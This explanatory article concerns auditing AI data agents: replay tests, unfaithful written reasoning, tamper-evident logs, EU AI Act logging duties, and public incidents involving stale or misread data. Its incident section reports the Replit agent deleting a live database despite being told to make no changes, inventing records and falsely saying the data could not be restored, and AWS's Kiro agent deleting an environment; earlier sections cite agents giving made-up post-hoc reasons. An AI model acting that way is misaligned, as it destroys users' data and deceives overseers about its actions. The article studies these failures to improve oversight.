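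A single replay isn't enough because a model's output varies. If the agent approved the letter in 19 of 20 runs with the note and in 3 of 20 without it, the note clearly mattered. Testing ten items one at a time this way would take 220 runs, including 20 with nothing removed. That would cost between $125 and $299 at the $0.57 to $1.36 per attempt that Ma and colleagues paid in their benchmark. The method can also miss an influence. If two notes both claim that the legal department cleared the documents, removing only one may change nothing.

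A person or a model has to read the evidence to decide whether it supports the agent's action. Wang and colleagues therefore advise companies that need auditable agents to log each step and spend the rest of the budget on replays and consistent review. Recording every token would cost more without answering either question.

None of the survey's 25 benchmark entries tests these methods across the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory to the final action and its repair. Some check whether a source supports a claim, and others check whether an agent uses tools safely or which step caused a failure. None measures whether a trace helps people undo the damage. Wang and colleagues argue that more tasks of the same kind wouldn't fill this gap. They call for labeled links between steps and for runs that other researchers can replay.

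The survey also found few reports of traces protected against later changes. It gathered works by following citations from 15 starting points, with no independent second reader, so it may have missed systems that do better.

### The agent's account of its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a trace can store this text. Sadalage and Chandrasekaran want companies to keep an agent's full reasoning, including the alternatives it rejected, so that they can later explain why the agent acted.

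However, written reasoning can omit what affected the model. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) reports similar evidence that agents' stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications made up afterwards. The bank's agent could likewise rely on the false note but attribute the approval entirely to the three checks.

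An agent's written reasoning can largely determine what it does, even when that reasoning contradicts the history it was given. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent worked through pairs of nearly identical histories, one with a file locked and the other with it unlocked, and decided whether to move the file. It moved the locked file in 4 pairs when it used its own reasoning, and in 39 when that was replaced with reasoning written for the unlocked version.

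These findings are compatible because a model can follow its written reasoning and still leave out something that shaped that reasoning. The text gives an auditor useful evidence of what may have gone wrong, but something may have influenced the model even if the text doesn't mention it.

An agent's written reasoning can also contain errors that an auditor can catch by reading it closely. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found, for example, that the agents it tested carried out the decisions they stated but often failed to draw the correct conclusion from their own reasoning.

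A trace should keep the agent's account separate from the events that software recorded. Wang and colleagues label each link in a trace as instrumented, inferred or declared, according to how it was added.

| Entry | Label | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions service returned "clear" | Instrumented: the software recorded it | What the agent received |
| The false note was in the prompt | Instrumented | That the agent had the note |
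| The agent usually declines without the note | Inferred: someone tested it with replays | That the note probably influenced the approval |
| "I approved because all three checks passed" | Declared: the model wrote it | That the model gave this explanation |

The 94% confidence score is also a declared entry if the model wrote it. The score is reliable only if about 94 of every 100 decisions with that score turn out to be right, which the bank would have to check.

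For a decision this large, the bank can use ordinary code to refuse every letter of credit unless all three checks pass. A record of the rule and its inputs then shows why the software allowed an approval. It remains uncertain why the agent proposed the approval, but this matters less.

### Altered and missing entries

A trace can be wrong if a failure occurs partway through an action. Suppose the agent sends an approval and the connection drops before a reply arrives. The approval will be missing from the trace if the software logs it only after a reply, but if the software logs it beforehand, the trace will show an approval that may never have happened.

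Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software that records an intended action before sending it and adds a second entry for the outcome afterwards. If no outcome arrives, the status stays "unknown" and the software doesn't simply send the action again. Zhang acknowledges that an administrator with direct database access can alter these records.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an access-control system for agents, computes the fingerprint of entry number *i* from the previous fingerprint, the entry's number and its content:

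$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, \text{entry}_i)$$

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the bars join the three parts. If someone edits entry 40 of 100, its fingerprint no longer matches the one used in entry 41. An administrator who controls the whole table could recompute every fingerprint from 40 to 100 and hide the edit. To prevent this, the company regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a place the administrator can't change. *NovaFabric* (2026) proposes sealing the record of an agent's whole session in a similar way and adding a trusted timestamp.

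A hash chain can't reveal that an entry was false or missing from the start. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even if a log only allows additions, an auditor has to trust the organization that operates it. The bank's regulator would do better to compare the trace with records from other systems, such as those of the sanctions service. If the bank's database log contains a lookup that is missing from the trace, the trace is incomplete, although the database log can't explain the approval.

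### The size of traces and the personal data in them

Traces grow quickly when they store every prompt in full, because an agent typically sends the model everything it has gathered so far at each step. Suppose a task has ten steps and each adds 10 KB of text. The ten prompts then add up to

$$10 + 20 + \dots + 100 = 550 \text{ KB}$$

Storing each piece once and linking to it would take 100 KB per decision. For an agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day, six months of traces would take about 18 GB this way, compared with about 100 GB if the pieces were stored repeatedly. Either amount is small for a company with a data warehouse, but storage becomes a serious cost if the company also keeps large query results or a copy of the data behind each decision.

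Personal data in traces is harder to handle. The bank's trace may contain the customer's identity documents, and an HR agent's trace may contain salaries. A developer who isn't allowed to query the salary table could read the same figures in the trace while fixing a fault. Traces therefore need access rules at least as strict as those on the data they contain. Wang and colleagues also recommend recording less, encrypting traces, deleting them after a set period and disclosing only the parts an auditor needs.

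Deletion conflicts with the hash chain, because removing an entry breaks the chain just as tampering does. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted content, keeps the fingerprints and adds an entry recording the erasure. An auditor can still verify that the decision was made and what the outcome was, but can no longer see the data behind it.

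Fingerprints can also leak short, predictable values. If a fingerprint covers only a birth date, anyone can recover the date by trying each of the roughly 36,500 days in the past century. Adding a secret random value before computing the fingerprint prevents this.

### What EU law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act contains logging duties for high-risk AI systems, a category the law defines by use. Three articles matter most.

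| Article | Whom it concerns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who must build systems that comply | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff could therefore be both. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires deployers to monitor such systems. Financial institutions can meet this duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

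None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment postponed them. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. In an article published on August 27, Sadalage and Chandrasekaran still present the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 as current, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The rules will apply from December 2, 2027, to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028, to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, machinery and toys.

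Many data agents will fall outside the rules even then. Reporting Product X's revenue isn't a high-risk use. The credit category covers only the creditworthiness of individuals, so it probably doesn't include an agent that approves letters of credit for companies, but it could well include one that decides whether a person gets a loan.

The law also requires less than Sadalage and Chandrasekaran suggest. They list reconstructing the "why" among the obligations that follow from Articles 12 and 19, although they concede that the law requires only the logs. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after its release and monitor its operation. The article doesn't mention a model's reasoning. It specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces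 in a crowd, where the log must include the times of use and the people who verified the result.

Data-protection law still applies to personal data in these logs, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A company therefore can't use the logging duty to justify keeping everything indefinitely.

Official technical standards would give companies more detail, and a system that followed them would be legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. For now, companies must decide which of an agent's steps count as events to log.

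## Cases in which automated systems acted on stale or misread data

A good trace could show whether bad data led to a harmful decision. The public rarely sees one, so outsiders must infer the causes of incidents from court rulings, company statements and leaks.

People often call any wrong output a data error, but the causes differ. Suppose an agent quotes the wrong price for Product X, which now costs $59.99:

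| Cause | What the agent read | What it quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | A price list that still has last week's price | $49.99 |
| Misread data | The correct price for a box of ten | $599.90 |
| Conflicting sources | $59.99 in the pricing system and $49.99 in a brochure | $49.99 |
| Invented content | No price at all | $54.99 |

Fresher data, clearer definitions and linked records can prevent outdated, misread and conflicting prices. They do little about invented prices, because there is no faulty record to correct. Many well-known AI mistakes involve invention, and for others nobody outside the company can tell whether they do.

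| Case | Kind of system | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia, 2015–2019 | Fixed program | Misread data |
| US veterans' contracts, 2025 | Program that sent each contract to a language model | Misread data or invention |
| Amazon's retail site, 2026 | AI tool advising an engineer | Old data |
| School strike in Minab, Iran, 2026 | Targeting software operated by military staff | Old data, with a newer record elsewhere |
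| Air Canada, 2022 | Chatbot | Unknown |
| Cursor, 2025 | Chatbot | Invention |
| Replit, 2025 | Agent | Excessive permissions and invention |
| Amazon Web Services, 2025 | Agent | Excessive permissions |

### Annual income treated as fortnightly income

The Australian government scheme popularly known as Robodebt sought to recover overpaid welfare benefits. A program compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income employers had reported to the tax office. If the two disagreed and the recipient didn't supply payslips, the program spread the annual income evenly over the fortnights.

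Averaging is harmless for someone with steady pay but not for a casual or seasonal worker. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims the full $600. Averaging turns this into an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to

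$$600 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 150) = 175$$

The program would therefore demand $425 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,525, from someone who owed nothing.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could ask an employer for missing payslips. Under Robodebt, welfare recipients had to get the payslips themselves, often years after they had left the job. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, a 2021 ruling that approved a settlement, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

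The cause is no longer seriously disputed, and the government conceded in court in 2019 that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. It is less clear how many of these people owed nothing, because some would have owed money even under a correct calculation.

In semantic-layer terms, Robodebt used annual income at too fine a grain. Snowflake's rule against splitting a metric by a finer-grained dimension would reject a query that broke annual income down by fortnight. But officials chose to average despite internal legal advice in 2014 warning that the method didn't fit the law, and a compiler can't prevent an error that people deliberately write into a definition.

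### A thousand contracts at $34 million each

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, looked for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote a program that used a language model to read the contracts and label those it classified as unnecessary "MUNCHABLE".

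ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that the program had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The program marked more than 2,000 contracts for cancellation.

ProPublica describes the false values both as hallucinated and as the result of misreading. The model may have taken $34 million from the wrong line of a document, or it may have invented the figure. The repetition suggests a shared cause but doesn't show which one.

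Simple checks would have exposed the problem. The program could have compared each value with the department's own payment records, or counted how often each value occurred. A thousand contracts at exactly $34 million would add up to $34 billion, which should have made someone suspicious.

Unclear instructions caused errors in addition to those caused by wrong values. Lavingia told the model to mark anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", and it marked a contract for internet service. beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts* quotes ProPublica's explanation that the instructions were unclear and conflicting. In another case, ProPublica reports, the model wrote that certain services were essential to accurate medical records and billing, but flagged the contract anyway as administrative support. The model had read that contract correctly but lacked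 a workable definition of a necessary service, written by somebody who knew how hospitals run.

Lavingia finished the first version of the AI tool on the second day on the job, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts*, and later admitted that "mistakes were made".

The harm is hard to establish because it isn't known whether a false value ever changed the department's decision on a contract. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, puts the number of canceled contracts at about 600, but that includes cancellations for any reason. The department says its employees reviewed contracts several times before canceling any. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations.

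### An outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon has made the clearest company admission about stale data. Its retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The statement doesn't describe the advice or identify the incident, so the six-hour outage may have had a different cause.

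Amazon calls this a user error and says the cause was "unrelated to AI". That is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which the engineer made the change on wrong advice from a tool that had relied on an old page. Amazon also says its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, which is a fair point about the size of the outage.

A visible date on the wiki page might have warned the engineer. Comparing the advice with the live system's settings before making the change would have been a stronger check. The tool may also have misread the page, because Amazon describes the advice as an inference and doesn't quote the wiki.

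The Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the later version omitted this. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the outages it reviewed. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because Amazon's statement covers about a week and the document covered months.

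Even the kind of system is uncertain. Roytburg quotes Amazon as blaming advice from "an agent", while Amazon's own page has "an AI tool".

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek article, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

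The Pentagon has investigated but had not released its findings by November 26. What follows rests mostly on unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

These accounts largely agree that the data was old. Chennamkulath explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. US databases still listed the school as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls and a separate entrance had long divided it from the base. Satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of US reporting by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

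In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A "last reviewed" date could therefore have been recent while the classification was years out of date. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late.

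The role of AI is much less certain. The military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user picks a target that AI has detected, compares the available weapons and orders the strike. The system therefore supports human decisions rather than acting alone.

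| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Maven propose the school? | Bloomberg's sources say that Maven included the site among its recommended targets | Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Should Maven have caught the old data? | Some military staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent records | Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence |
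| Did a language model choose targets? | The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, built into Maven, suggested about 1,000 on the first day | The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets |
| Who was to blame? | Investigators cited over-reliance on AI along with old intelligence | Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI |

EconoTimes relays Bloomberg's account, and 凤凰网 reports what military staff expected and how Palantir replied about the data. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) includes Palantir's broader denial. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest, so Claude may have been indirectly involved. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers who didn't compare new satellite photos with old ones had little reason to doubt the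 record.

The military apparently did have a check for outdated intelligence. CNN's sources said the target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to CNN's reporting carried by KEYT, a California television station.

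This is hard to reconcile with staff waiting for Maven to flag old data. Perhaps the database showed warnings that Maven didn't pass on, or perhaps commanders saw the warnings but the people preparing the targets did not. The unpublished findings may explain the discrepancy.

Several controls might have prevented the strike. A link between the two databases would have put the 2019 note beside the target. Software could have blocked the target until somebody looked at a current image, instead of showing a warning that commanders could dismiss. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing targets with public maps and having a person review any mismatch. US doctrine already includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it's unclear whether anyone did it for this one. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

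More accurate AI would not have fixed the old record. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that past civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can make such errors happen faster if it only copies current military tasks.

### Wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page on the airline's website that stated the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

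In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

The ruling doesn't establish that the chatbot hallucinated, though many people cite the case as an AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The chatbot might have used an old policy, misread the current one or invented the 90-day rule. The conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have followed a fixed script.

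Air Canada was publishing two incompatible answers, one through its chatbot and one on its website. It could have found the conflict by asking the chatbot routine policy questions and comparing its replies with the website. If both had drawn on one stored policy, a scripted chatbot could not have contradicted the website, although a language model still could have.

### Inventions and destructive agents

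In April 2025, a support chatbot for Cursor, an AI coding tool, told customers who kept getting logged out that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell then explained that no such policy existed. Fresher records wouldn't have helped because the chatbot had invented the policy, but the company could have required it to link each policy claim to an actual document.

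In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It had also filled a database with fictional people. Afterwards it told Lemkin that the deleted data could not be restored, which was false. This is the best-known case of an agent damaging data, though stale or misread data was mostly not the problem.

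The agent wrote that it had seen empty query results and "panicked". If the results were real, it may have misread them as a sign of a fault, but this is only the agent's own explanation. The more certain failure is that the agent had permission to delete live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. The public account comes mainly from Lemkin's and Masad's posts.

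Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a similar incident that December. The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system that customers use to explore their costs. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error here too. Nothing in the report suggests that the agent had read old or faulty data, so a freshness check would not have helped. Narrower permissions or a required approval could have prevented the incident.

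### Why so few cases are public

There seems to be no well-documented public case of an agent that queried a company's data warehouse, got a stale or misread figure and acted on it without a person in between. That is weak evidence that such cases are rare.

If an agent reports $3.8 million for Product X instead of $3.5 million, the sales director may never find out. An employee who notices will usually correct the figure and move on. Even if the mistake costs money, the company generally has no reason to publish it and may have good reasons to keep it private.

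Cases tend to become public when they harm outsiders, end up in court or reach a journalist. The VA's use of AI was undisclosed until ProPublica obtained the code. Amazon published its explanation only after critical press coverage. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, without which the tribunal would have had much less evidence.

Incident databases collect such reports, but they can't supply facts that no one has disclosed. *Incident 1492*, the AI Incident Database's entry on Minab, describes the system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated. That caution is appropriate, but it leaves the cause unsettled. The entry lists only two reports, and the database labels the entry's risk classification as machine-generated.

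OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War, Leading to Civilian Casualties* (2026) is less careful. This entry in the OECD's automated incident monitor has an AI-generated summary, and its explanation states that the AI system "directly contributed" to the strike, although the extent of that contribution remains disputed. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

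People also introduce errors when they retell a case. One report filed with the AI Incident Database dates the veterans' contract tool to early 2023, under the Trump administration, almost two years before that administration took office. Amazon described an engineer taking advice, but Claw Times, a website about AI agents, wrote that an agent read the old wiki and changed the retail site by itself. Anyone who counted incidents from such summaries would wrongly record this one as the act of an autonomous agent.

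### No error rate from public cases

The number of published incidents depends on four things:

$$\text{published cases} = \text{decisions} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share noticed} \times \text{share published}$$

For company data agents, none of the four is known across the industry. Suppose agents make a million decisions and the public hears of one error. If people notice one error in ten and publish one in a hundred of those, the expected number of errors is 1,000, a rate of 0.1%. If they publish only one in a thousand, the same single report corresponds to an expected 10,000 errors, or 1%.

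Dividing one famous mistake by the total number of decisions doesn't give the error rate. Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One known error among them doesn't imply an error rate of 0.1%, because the Pentagon has not published a review of the other strikes.

Between 2013 and 2015, the US state of Michigan used a program called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims, partly by looking for conflicts between what employers and claimants had reported. The state later reviewed its fraud findings. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of the 40,195 findings the program had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which people had some involvement.

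These rates apply only to people whom the state had accused of fraud, and they don't measure how today's agents perform. MiDAS was a fixed program that treated conflicting records as evidence of dishonesty, though many had innocent explanations. The difference between the two rates may also partly reflect which cases people handled. But Michigan could calculate the rates only because it had kept the cases and rechecked them.

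A company can do the same on a smaller scale by rechecking a random sample of its agents' answers. If a reviewer checks 300 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because with a 1% error rate, a sample that size would have no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). To show with the same confidence that an agent errs less than once in 10,000 decisions, the reviewer would need to check about 30,000 and find no errors.
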